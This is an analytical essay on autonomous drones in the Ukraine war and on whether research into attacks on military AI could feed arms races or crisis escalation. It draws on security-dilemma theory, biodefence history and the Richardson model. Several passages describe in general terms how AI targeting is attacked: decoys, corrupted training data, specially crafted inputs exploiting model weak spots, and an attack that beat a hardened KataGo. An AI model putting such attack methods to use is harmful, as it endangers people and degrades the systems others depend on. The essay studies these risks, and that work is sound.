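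In March 2025, CSIS reported that piloted drones hit their targets about 10% to 20% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for drones that navigated on their own. A unit could destroy a target with one or two self-navigating drones instead of eight or nine piloted ones. The study was based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting a large improvement. CSIS counted landing within a reasonable radius as a hit and did not separate misses caused by jamming from those caused by unskilled pilots.

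Russia and Ukraine adopted fibre-optic drones on a large scale to counter jamming before they did the same with autonomy. Both had trouble making machine learning work on drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre optics instead, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable limits how far, how high and how nimbly the drone can fly. A 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from about $300, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026). Russia depends on the cable much more than Ukraine does.

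Rivals also adapt by improving their radio links. Ukrainian units want radios that hop between frequencies, and many use Starlink, a satellite service that is very hard to jam. Russian forces have lost almost all access to Starlink, so they have fewer ways to keep a pilot in control at long range.

Software can also take over when the link fails. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, the drone's computer locks onto that patch of the image, and the drone keeps flying towards it if the signal disappears. Russia's cheap Molniya drone works this way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes its guidance as a practical response to electronic warfare. The software needs little computing power because it follows a moving object that stands out from the background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a car. Unlike a cable, it adds little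 weight, so the drone keeps its range and explosive load. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the much more expensive Lancets.

Russia's V2U drone chooses its own target. Ukrainian military intelligence, which published details of the drone in June 2025, noted that it had only one satellite-navigation module. The agency thought this probably meant that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine's Sumy Oblast*. CSIS reports that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems for mobile-phone networks, but those from October and November did not.

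Jamming achieves nothing against a drone that has no radio control. Late in the Second World War, the RAF sent aircraft to jam Germany's V2 rockets, which it thought were controlled by radio. It lost some of the aircraft before discovering that the rockets had no radio control.

Most of the evidence about the V2U comes from Ukraine, which has reasons to publicise a frightening Russian weapon. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) qualified the first details with "if these reports are true". Recovered drones examined later provide stronger evidence, but their parts alone do not show how well they pick targets. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked.

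### How common autonomous targeting is

Drones now do most of the killing in Ukraine. In September 2026, the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said they accounted for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Very few of these drones choose their own targets. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

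Lock-on guidance has since become much more common. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have it, according to *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* on the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg. All the Molniya versions in mass production include it. But a person still chooses the target, so counting these drones as autonomous weapons would greatly overstate the change.

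In October 2026, Ukrainian arms makers told RBC-Ukraine, for its article *Год до войны без людей*, that most combat systems leave the decision to fire to a commander or operator. Besides the V2U, an important exception is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. Its targets are machines, so a mistake is less likely to kill someone.

### How far jamming caused the move to autonomy

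Sweijs and colleagues call the disruption of radio signals the "primary driver" of AI-enabled drones. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS also described the use of AI in drones as part of the two armies' race in radio communications, Defense Daily reported. The design of the weapons supports this view. The Molniya's software takes over when jamming usually breaks the link, and other drones compare camera images with stored maps because satellite signals are unreliable.

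Other pressures would have existed without any jamming. Ukraine's main aim is to spare its soldiers, according to CSIS, because Russia has many more. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that 200,000 Ukrainian troops are absent without leave and that front-line units are at 50% to 60% of authorised strength. Drone pilots are also targets. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week to Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. An expert in Ukraine's drone forces told the Kyiv Independent that Russia has its own shortage and over four months recruited only 16% of the students it wanted as drone operators.

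Remote control also keeps people away from the front, so a shortage of soldiers does not lead directly to autonomy. Ukrainian ground robots held positions for 45 days in late 2025 while operators controlled them from safe locations. But jamming makes remote control unreliable, so jamming and the shortage together push harder toward autonomy than either does alone. The shortage alone favours autonomy most where software lets one person manage several drones or lets a beginner do a skilled pilot's work. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

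Guidance software can also save money. If an ordinary drone costs $400 and hits its target 15% of the time, the midpoint of CSIS's range, each hit costs about $2,670. If guidance software raised the hit rate to 75%, each hit would cost less as long as the drone's price stayed below $2,000, five times that of the ordinary drone. But jamming is one reason ordinary drones miss so often, so part of this saving is due to jamming.

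Distance also breaks drones' communication links. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, describes Ukrainian strike drones with ranges of 30 to 200 kilometres that use AI to home in on their targets. Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by drones in this class in May 2026. The Hornet, one such drone, communicates through Starlink, but Zhluktenko said that a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellites and cut the connection. Software that completes the attack after the connection is lost would be useful even if Russia had no jammers.

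The importance of jamming therefore depends on which task the software takes over:

| Task the software takes over | Contribution of jamming | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellites | Main cause | Few |
| Finishing an attack on a target chosen by a person | Probably the largest cause | Links that fail in a dive or at long range, unskilled pilots, cost per hit |
| Intercepting incoming drones | Small | Attacks too fast and too numerous for people to approve each shot |
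| Choosing a target on the ground | Important but not sufficient | Shortage of pilots, long range, danger of transmitting |

The last row is the most uncertain. Jamming explains why a drone must be able to finish an attack alone, but a person can still choose the target before the signal fails. Russia may have removed the V2U's modem because of jamming, but it may also have wanted to save money, hide the drone from equipment that detects transmissions, or launch more drones than it has pilots for.

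Without jamming, the war would probably still have produced interceptors that fire on their own and some long-range drones that guide themselves to a target, but later and in smaller numbers. Countermeasures were the main cause of autonomous navigation and probably of lock-on guidance. There is much weaker evidence that countermeasures also led to software that chooses targets, and it comes mainly from one Russian drone.

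### Attacks on the link and attacks on the autonomy

Jamming gives a rival a reason to make its drones more autonomous, because a drone that doesn't need a communication link can keep working without one. Decoys and disguises can have the opposite effect by making autonomous drones less useful.

Suppose a piloted drone hits its target with probability r if its link works, and jamming breaks the link with probability j. An autonomous drone hits with probability a. The rival gets more hits from the autonomous drone when

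a > r(1 − j)

Deception gives a rival a reason to keep people in control only if it works better on software than on people. Suppose piloted drones hit 70% of their targets when their links work, and autonomous drones hit 40%. Autonomy is then the better choice once jamming breaks more than 43% of links. If decoys cut the autonomous drones' hit rate to 20% but did not fool human pilots, the rival would prefer pilots until jamming broke 71% of links. If the decoys also halved the pilots' hit rate, the threshold would return to 43%, because both hit rates would have fallen by the same proportion.

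The war provides some indirect evidence for this. When machine-learning drones performed poorly in 2024 and early 2025, both armies chose drones that a pilot controlled through a cable. But ordinary technical problems may explain the poor performance, and there is little evidence that an army has returned control to people because an enemy deceived its software.

A rival can also improve its software. CSIS found that target-recognition models in Ukraine need constant updates as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images partly so that they can retrain them quickly. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has developed Mushtra-E, which automates the retraining of drones' image software and has a version for units in the field. This shows that Russian engineers want to fix the software faster, but not that they can. By August 2025,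 industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

A more worrying response is for the rival to make its weapon less selective. If paint and netting stop a drone from recognising military trucks, its designers could program it to attack anything that moves like a vehicle. That would defeat many disguises and endanger every civilian driver in the area. Researchers who test a disguise should therefore consider how the rival could get around it, as well as whether it works.

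An army would probably jam and deceive at the same time, which weakens the rival's incentive to return control to people. If jamming breaks 80% of links, the piloted drone in the example hits only 14% of the time, so even an autonomous drone whose hit rate decoys have reduced to 20% is the better choice. The rival would keep its autonomous drones and work on making them harder to fool. Deception favours human control only if the rival has a link that still works, such as a cable or a satellite connection, and few commanders would refrain from attacking an enemy's links to encourage it to use pilots.

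## How the research could feed an arms race

During the war in Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a reason to let software do more of the pilot's work. Research into attacks on autonomous weapons could have a similar effect in peacetime if a rival learns of the research and fears its purpose.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of this kind of fear. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. This is the security dilemma, and it can leave states feeling threatened by each other even if none of them wants a war. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain's foreign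 secretary, Edward Grey, objected that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could threaten Berlin.

The severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. Jervis calls it doubly dangerous when attacking is easier and the preparations look alike. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first. When defending is easier and preparing to defend looks different from preparing to attack, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its plans. Jervis thought that for most of history defence was easier but hard to distinguish from offence. States in that position alarm each other somewhat but can safely react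 slowly.

The dilemma also depends on what a state would lose by trusting a rival that turned out to be hostile. A state that could survive the mistake can wait for clearer evidence, but a military that relied heavily on autonomous weapons might feel unable to, because a single hidden flaw could disable a whole fleet at once.

### Whether outsiders could tell defence from attack

Jervis considers a measure purely defensive if it keeps an enemy out of a country's territory but cannot help anyone enter the enemy's. Fortifications, early-warning systems and decoys around an air base come close, although even measures like these can support an offensive. Egypt's air defences, for example, covered its attack on Israel in 1973, and a disguised truck can carry an invading army's ammunition.

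An attack on a weapon's software can be defensive, as when a military fools a drone that has crossed its border. But the same laboratory could also produce a method for fooling the interceptors that guard a rival's cities, which would clear the way for bombers.

Jervis also thought that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. An attack on a rival's drones that a military keeps secret for later use depends on surprise, so it would look offensive even if the military meant to use it only against an invader.

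Research on hunting submarines raised a similar problem during the Cold War. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are mainly useful for retaliation, so a state could show that it did not plan to strike first if it gave up the means to find its rival's submarines. Jervis argued that the state would still want the research to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and that its navy would still need to protect shipping from ordinary attack submarines. He thought a navy could, with difficulty, design forces that protected shipping without endangering missile submarines. A military could similarly limit its attack research to the weapons most likely to be used against its own troops and cities, but this would reassure a rival only if the rival believed the limit was real.

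Biologists and diplomats have tried for decades to separate defensive research from offensive research. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes a 1970 attempt by its author, who concluded that the distinction was perhaps possible but depended largely on what the observer already knew or suspected about a country's whole programme, which made the reasoning circular. The problem remains, and NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) identifies the difficulty of proving malicious intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the critical weakness of the treaty banning biological weapons.

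In 1993, an American military intelligence centre listed 40 features, such as the treatment of waste and the direction of air pressure, that could help inspectors distinguish a biological weapons facility from a legitimate one. But laboratories that attack image software and laboratories that protect it both need computers, cameras and a test range. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that AI generally has no built-in leaning towards offence or defence, and that the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. The Chinese company RealAI sells a product that automatically builds test cases to fool models. It markets the product as a defence, but Defense One points out that such tools also teach their users how to attack an opponent's algorithms.

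Outsiders could learn more about a state's intentions from what it does after the research. A rival has good reason to worry if the state equips front-line units with devices that work only on the rival's air-defence drones and practises using them before a simulated invasion. It has much less reason to worry if the state hands out camouflage and publishes advice for truck drivers. Software-only attacks are the hardest to judge, because they need no factory and a unit can receive them overnight.

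### Rivals respond with more or better weapons

The research could feed an arms race most directly if a rival hears of it and builds more or better weapons to make up for the failures it expects. But the rival could also decide that autonomous weapons are no longer worth buying.

Suppose a drone costs $2,000 and hits its target half the time, so each hit costs $4,000. An attack that halves the hit rate raises this to $8,000. If the rival has a missile that costs $6,000 per hit, it should switch to missiles and buy fewer drones. If the missile costs $20,000 per hit, the drone is still the better choice, and the rival needs twice as many drones to get the same number of hits. Attack research is therefore most likely to discourage autonomous weapons where the rival has a reasonable alternative. For cheap attack drones, there is often no alternative at a similar price.

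In peacetime, the rival doesn't know how well the attack works. It may know only that someone is funding research into flaws in its weapons, and may assume the attack works well. But the adaptation in Ukraine is weak evidence that such research could feed an arms race, because the two armies were responding to jammers already in use, not to research.

### Surrogates can resemble the weapons a state fears

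A realistic surrogate for an autonomous weapon may be close to a working weapon. Biological defence illustrates the risk. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) traces the American practice to a committee of scientists that reported in 1942 that "preparation for defense necessitates a knowledge of the offense".

During the Second World War, the United States and Britain had little solid intelligence about German and Japanese biological weapons. They assumed that their enemies had already made any advance they were making themselves, and a 1944 estimate called it "safe to assume" that Germany was ahead with anthrax. Germany had no biological weapons programme. Japan had one, but it was dropping plague-infested fleas, not developing anthrax bombs. The American programme had cost more than $44 million by the end of the war, or about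 $500 million in 2006 dollars, and was far more sophisticated than anything Germany or Japan had.

The wartime programme also outlived the threat that had justified it. In 1949, another committee recommended mainly better medical and civil defences. A year later, the military decided to develop biological weapons instead, hoping to deter attacks by threatening retaliation. During the 1950s and 1960s, the military ran hundreds of tests and adopted eight agents for use against people and five against crops, before President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. The wartime research was not the only cause, because the Cold War gave the military other reasons to want these weapons. But the research left the military with an existing organisation and years of experience.

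Okutani's history also gives evidence that at least some defences did not require detailed knowledge of the attack. The programme's first project was a vaccine for rinderpest, a cattle disease, and the researchers began it without elaborate studies of how an enemy might use the virus. Within two years they had a plant and a stockpile. It was the only successful vaccine that the programme developed and produced during the war.

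The dispute returned in September 2001, when the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, describes them:

| Project | What it was meant to do | Closest equivalent in attack research |
|---|---|---|
| Jefferson | Reproduce a modified anthrax strain made by Russian scientists and check whether the American vaccine worked against it | Copying a known drone's software to test a disguise |
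| Clear Vision | Rebuild and test a Soviet-designed bomblet for spreading germs | Building a working copy of a rival's weapon |
| Bacchus | Build a mock factory from ordinary commercial equipment to see whether it could produce a harmless stand-in for anthrax | Checking whether a small group could assemble an autonomous weapon from shop-bought parts |

The government said all three projects were legal because their purpose was defensive. Some legal scholars replied that Clear Vision broke the treaty, which bans devices for delivering germs whatever the purpose. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations it made to reassure other countries. Tucker argues that Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of a violation if Iran had done the same work in secret.

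Supporters of such research, including Petro and Carus in *Biological threat characterization research* (2005), argued that intelligence on biological threats is often unclear or late, and that experiments can show which dangers are real. The Department of Homeland Security reviewed every project at its new biodefence centre for compliance with the treaty before work began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). Critics wanted reviewers from outside the department. One critic was James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty and who wrote *Biodefense crossing the line* with Leitenberg and Spertzel.

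Tucker feared that rivals would start or expand similar programmes, which might gradually turn to making weapons. Christian Enemark argued in *United States biodefense, international law and the problem of intent* that the projects made biological attacks more likely by weakening the norm against causing disease on purpose. But Tucker names no country that began a weapons programme because of the three American projects. The episode is good evidence that such research arouses suspicion, but much weaker evidence that it starts an arms race.

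This route is less dangerous with autonomous weapons than with germs. No treaty bans autonomous weapons outright, and the United States is openly building its own, so a foreign-style drone at an American test range adds little to what rivals already fear. A surrogate can also be harmless. To test whether paint confuses a drone, researchers need its camera and recognition software but not its explosives.

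The greater danger is building surrogates for weapons that do not exist yet. Tucker warned of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an opponent would solve a technical problem as one's own engineers would. The wartime planners who expected German anthrax bombs made this mistake. If researchers build the swarm they imagine a rival will develop next, in order to find its flaws, they will have designed a new weapon and may learn little about the rival. Tucker opposed creating hypothetical germs but accepted that drugs and vaccines may occasionally need to be tested against strains that other countries had already made. By the same reasoning, copying a recovered V2U is easier to justify than inventing its successor.

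### Hardening removes a reason not to field a weapon

A state can feed the race even if it tests only its own systems. Its commanders may have held back a weapon because they did not trust it, and fixing the weapon's flaws gives them less reason to do so. In Ukraine, for instance, both armies chose cable-controlled drones over unreliable software, and better software would have made autonomy more attractive sooner.

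More reliable weapons may also make states more willing to go to war. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start or escalate a conflict. They think this effect grows as the weapons become more capable, even if the weapons kill fewer civilians, so better engineering cannot remove it.

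If a state doesn't harden its weapons against attack, it leaves faults in weapons it may field anyway. Russia deployed the V2U without waiting for proof that it could resist deception, and an unreliable weapon may kill people a more reliable one would not. Hardening is therefore most likely to speed up an arms race when a military refuses to field weapons that fail their tests, and mainly prevents accidents when the military would field them regardless.

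Partly hardening a weapon may be worse than not hardening it at all. If the weapon passes tests against every known attack, a general may give it too much autonomy, even though a new attack may still work, as one did against hardened versions of the Go program KataGo.

### Attacks leak or spread

Research can also add to the danger if someone steals it. Tucker thought trusted insiders posed the greatest risk, which background checks could reduce but not remove. In 2008, the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A New York Times article (2008), reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said the case tied the country's biodefence programme directly to its deadliest biological attack. It called for work in fewer laboratories and for treatments that protect against several germs at once. It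 said researchers could develop most of these treatments without handling the deadly germs until the final stages.

Stolen hacking tools are a closer parallel, because anyone can copy a file without the owner noticing. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread around the world, locking computers for ransom and disrupting British hospitals. In June, another program, NotPetya, used it in an attack that began in Ukraine and damaged companies in many other countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya, which would mean that two rivals of the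 United States used a tool it had apparently developed.

A leaked attack on a drone would probably do less damage than EternalBlue did. EternalBlue worked on widely used software, and the programs built on it could copy themselves between computers. A pattern that confuses one drone model's camera has to be printed and carried to the right place. The leak might even discourage autonomous weapons for a while, because everyone would know how to defeat that model. However, a flaw in widely used image software could affect many countries' drones, including those of the state that found it.

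A leaked surrogate could do more to spread autonomous weapons than a leaked pattern, which shows a thief how to fool a drone. The thief may be able to load the surrogate's trained software into a drone of their own. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to spread worldwide anyway and consider restrictions on AI hardware and software futile. If they are right, a leak would mostly let the thief get the weapons sooner.

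### A simple model of an arms race

These routes push in different directions, and a model makes it easier to see when the net effect would be harmful. Lewis Fry Richardson was a physicist and a Quaker who began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews the result. For two countries that behave identically, the equations are

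dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = ax − my + g

*x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and *dx/dt* and *dy/dt* are how fast those levels change. Each country builds more when its rival has more, and the coefficient *a* is the strength of that reaction. Each builds less as its own arsenal grows, because weapons are costly or seem less worth having, and the coefficient *m* is the strength of this restraint. The constant *g* is standing hostility, which makes a country arm even if its rival has nothing.

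The race settles when neither level is changing. Since the countries are identical, x and y are then equal, so ax − mx + g = 0, which gives

x = g / (m − a)

| Case | g | m | a | Level at which each country settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Stronger reaction to the rival | 1 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 20 |
| More restraint | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both rise by the same amount | 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 10 |

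The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for autonomous weapons. When reaction and restraint are nearly equal, a small change in either can have a large effect. In this example, a 10% increase in a doubles both arsenals. If a equals or exceeds m, both arsenals grow until something outside the model stops them.

Attack research could change any of the three constants. A rival that fears a disabling attack may react more strongly to each new weapon it sees, which raises a. Discovering a secret programme may make a rival more hostile, and raising g from 1 to 1.5 would lift the level from 10 to 15. Hardening can make weapons more worth having, which lowers m. But if the research convinces governments that autonomous weapons are easy to fool, they will see each additional weapon as a worse purchase, which raises m. If hostility is unchanged, the research dampens the race when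 it raises m by more than it raises a.

A state cannot avoid the effect by keeping its own reaction unchanged. If only the rival's reaction rises to 0.55, the rival settles at about 13.5 and the other country at about 12.9, because it still responds to the rival's larger arsenal. The change would also be slow. If both countries start at 10 and a rises to 0.55 for both, they take about 14 years to get halfway to 20, with time measured in years. A government that saw no effect after two or three years could not conclude that its research was harmless.

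Smith notes that an arms race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would be stable on its own. If the three countries are identical, each reacts to two rivals, so the level at which the race settles becomes g/(m − 2a). With the starting values, m − 2a is negative and the race never settles. This is a reason to be cautious about applying a two-country model to the United States and China, since both also watch what Russia does.

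The model is better for organising the argument than for making predictions. Richardson himself described its equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested it on the military spending of the two alliances before the First World War, which grew exponentially, as the equations allow. But spending can grow the same way because of pressures inside each country, or because both countries are responding to a third. Smith reports limited evidence that any stable version of the equations fits real spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both became nuclear powers.

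### The American and Chinese record

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has a developed body of writing on what it calls counter-AI warfare. Defense One describes an article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, that names three targets:

- **Data.** Troops feed an opponent's systems junk or corrupted examples and use coatings and transmitters to make one vehicle's radar, heat and even engine vibration resemble another's.
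- **Algorithms.** Specially made inputs exploit a model's weak spots or send it on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power.** Missiles or hackers strike data centres and links, or electromagnetic noise ties up the computers an opponent has on the battlefield.

According to the article, hitting all three at once is the most reliable approach. Other PLA analysts urge planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, which is plainly attack research. The PLA is also preparing for attacks on its own systems. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment practised telling real targets from fake ones, and a 2024 study looked at how underwater drones could ignore decoys that imitate a ship's sound.

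American writers cite this work as a reason to act. Defense One warns of a "deception gap" and recommends testing American systems more and holding exercises against opponents equipped with AI and decoys. A CSET study of the PLA's published requests to suppliers advises Washington to invest in deception and in resilience against Chinese surveillance, and to prepare to counter the AI that helps Chinese commanders make decisions. It also advises talking to Beijing about how both sides use such AI. In Congress, Harrigan's amendment singles out China too.

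If the United States and China were reacting to each other's attack research, each should step up its work after learning of the other's, and its planners should cite the other's work as a reason. The order of events partly fits, since the Defense Science Board called for exploiting rivals' weaknesses in 2020 and the Chinese examples that Defense One dates are all from August 2023 or later. But Defense One cites no Chinese author who gives the American report as a reason. It links the PLA's work to lessons from the war in Ukraine, where neither country is fighting. Two armies studying the same war could reach similar conclusions without responding to each other, one of the patterns that Smith warns can look like an arms race.

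The close resemblance between the Chinese targets and the Board's list of methods is also only weak evidence of copying. Every military AI system needs data, a model and a computer, so anyone planning to attack one will come up with much the same list.

There is better evidence that China reacts to American weapons. CSET found that many of the PLA's requests aimed to counter perceived American advantages, especially ships, submarines and satellites. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting more than carrying out a settled build-up. It was responding to forces that the United States has had for decades, not to American research on fooling Chinese drones.

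Public evidence suggests that the United States and China are mostly pursuing this research in parallel, as part of a wider rivalry. The United States may be starting to react to China more directly, as American proposals now name Chinese programmes as their target. English-language accounts of Chinese military writing provide only limited evidence of Beijing's motives, and secret programmes on either side could change this assessment.

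The research could also encourage restraint, because an army that studies how to fool machines may trust its own a little less. Some of the Chinese writing suggests this. PLA Daily warned that commanders may come to depend on AI and amplify the biases in its training data, and it recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers learn when to overrule the machine. In 2024, Lieutenant General He Lei called for tight limits on AI in war and for humans to keep authority over life-and-death decisions. But according to CSET, the PLA also wants AI to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, which pushes it to rely on AI more.

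### Whether the race would continue anyway

Supporters of attack research can reply that states have other reasons for building autonomous weapons, all of which would remain if the research stopped. Simmons-Edler and colleagues provide plenty of evidence of these reasons, although they want the weapons restricted. Armed forces hope to lose fewer soldiers and to replace expensive crewed aircraft with cheap drones. By 2024, 16 countries had at least 24 models of loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon aimed to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years, and China and Russia planned to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030.

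The reply convincingly shows that the arms race would continue without the research. In Richardson's terms, hostility and the reaction to rivals' weapons would remain, and so would the arsenals. But the research could still make the race faster or larger, since in the model even a small increase in reaction could have a large effect.

Planners may also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A planner who argues that China will study American weapons whatever Washington does may be making the same omission.

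Militaries would gain little by holding back from much of this research. China is unlikely to build more weapons because American soldiers have tested camouflage against a recovered drone, and the soldiers would be worse off without the test. But a secret stock of attacks on China's air defences would give China a stronger reason to react, and each country would have less to fear from the other if neither kept one. The argument that the arms race would continue anyway is therefore a good defence of the tests, but it does little to justify the stockpile.

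## What attacks on autonomous systems could do in a crisis

In a crisis, governments may have only hours to correct a mistaken view of a rival, rather than the years an arms race gives them. Attacks on autonomous systems could damage strategic stability, a condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. A government may mistake a malfunction for an attack. An attack on conventional forces may also disrupt the command of nuclear weapons. And a state may attack early because it expects its rival to fix the flaw that the attack exploits.

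### Mistaking a malfunction for an attack

Suppose a state's patrol drones fail during a standoff at sea, and its commanders have to judge whether the rival caused it. Bayes' rule shows how to do this:

P(attack | failure) = P(failure | attack) × P(attack) / P(failure)

P(attack) is the chance of an attack, as estimated before anyone knows of the failure. P(failure | attack) is the chance that an attacked drone fails, and P(failure) is the chance that a drone fails for any reason.

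In an invented example, the rival attacks 5% of patrols, an attacked drone fails 80% of the time and an untouched one fails 2% of the time. In 1,000 patrols, the rival attacks 50 drones and 40 of them fail. Of the 950 untouched drones, 19 fail. Attacks therefore account for 40 of the 59 failures, or 68%. If untouched drones fail 10% of the time instead, 95 of them fail, and attacks account for only 30% of all failures.

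A failure is therefore more likely to have been caused by an attack if the weapon is reliable. Reliability still helps, because commanders have only 19 accidental failures they could mistake for attacks, instead of 95. But even with the reliable drone, a government that retaliated after every failure would be wrong roughly a third of the time.

If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 20%, then when the reliable drone fails, the chance that it was attacked is 91%. Innocent failures probably become more common in a crisis too, as commanders send drones to unfamiliar places and fly them harder. If the innocent failure rate has risen to 10%, the chance of an attack is 67%, but an officer relying on peacetime records will still estimate 91%.

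Several failures at once may be weaker evidence than they seem. Two unrelated failures would raise the original 68% to 99%, but drones that share software and fly through the same fog tend to fail together, so the second failure may add almost no evidence.

Evidence that could show whether a system was attacked or malfunctioned on its own is often missing. The philosopher David Danks noted in IEEE Spectrum in 2020 that some surveillance systems process data on the sensor and pass on only what looks unusual. The original image, in which a person might have spotted the deception, may be gone by the time an analyst wants to check it. An attacker also has a reason to imitate an ordinary malfunction, because this delays the repair.

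Even when a military confirms an attack, it may not know who carried it out. If the rival is responsible for three-quarters of such attacks, the 68% chance of an attack means only a 51% chance that the rival carried one out.

A deceived weapon could also hit a neutral ship. The weapon's owner would blame the rival's deception, and the ship's government would have little reason to believe it. A state could also order a strike and call it a malfunction. The Atlantic Council warns that autonomy creates conditions for this kind of plausible deniability.

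An AI error has already come close to causing a confrontation. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial vessel after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to intercepted signals and open-source data. A rival that corrupted such data only to protect its forces from a targeting system could provoke a boarding by accident.

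### Disrupting nuclear command by accident

A government relies on a network of sensors, communications links and people to detect a nuclear attack and order a response. Parts of this network may also serve conventional forces, an overlap that the nuclear security expert James Acton calls entanglement. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) sets out Acton's argument that in a war between the United States and China or Russia, each side would want to attack shared systems to weaken the other's conventional operations. Over the course of the war, these attacks could badly damage nuclear command on one or both sides. The victim might then conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

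An attack on drones could also cut off a rival's warnings of missile launches if it disabled equipment that serves both. For example, an attacker might stop drones that communicate by satellite by disabling the satellite, which may also carry those warnings. Decoys and printed patterns pose much less of this risk because they affect only the sensors pointed at them.

Schneider argues that the layout of the network matters. A few large hubs are efficient but leave the network open to a crippling attack. If the hubs carry both nuclear and conventional traffic, a conventional campaign is most likely to lead unintentionally to nuclear use. Many small nodes with several routes between them are harder to disable, but if they also carry both kinds of traffic, their complexity makes accidents more likely. Separate, dispersed networks are the most resilient and the most expensive.

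Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that exploit trust in data. Deceiving an AI system can exploit that trust, because the system then shows a commander a false picture that looks normal. Jamming is often easier to notice because it leaves the commander with a blank screen.

These claims are hypotheses drawn from network theory. Schneider also reports that surveys, wargames and studies of past cyber operations have found little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. This evidence is reassuring about cyberattacks in general, but little of it covers attacks on nuclear command, which are rare and secret.

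### Using an attack before the rival repairs the flaw

Because rivals repair flaws, the owner of an attack may feel pressure to use it while it still works. A simple model shows when this pressure could start a war. Let p be the chance that war will come anyway, A the value of the attack in that war, and d the chance that the rival will repair the flaw if the owner waits. Assume that using the attack now makes war certain, and let C be the cost of a war that would otherwise not have happened. Early use then looks worthwhile when pdA is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when

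p > C / (C + dA)

Suppose the harm from an unnecessary war would be five times the attack's value. If the flaw it exploits has a 10% chance of being gone before the war, leaders should use the attack early only if they are at least 98% sure that war is coming. If the flaw has a 90% chance of being gone, the threshold falls to 85%. If they expect a small clash whose harm would be no greater than the attack's value, the same change lowers the threshold from 91% to 53%.

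A short-lived attack is therefore most tempting when leaders expect to lose little in a fight, as they might if the first targets have no crew. Research by Erik Lin-Greenberg, cited by the Atlantic Council, gives some support to that expectation. It found that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft.

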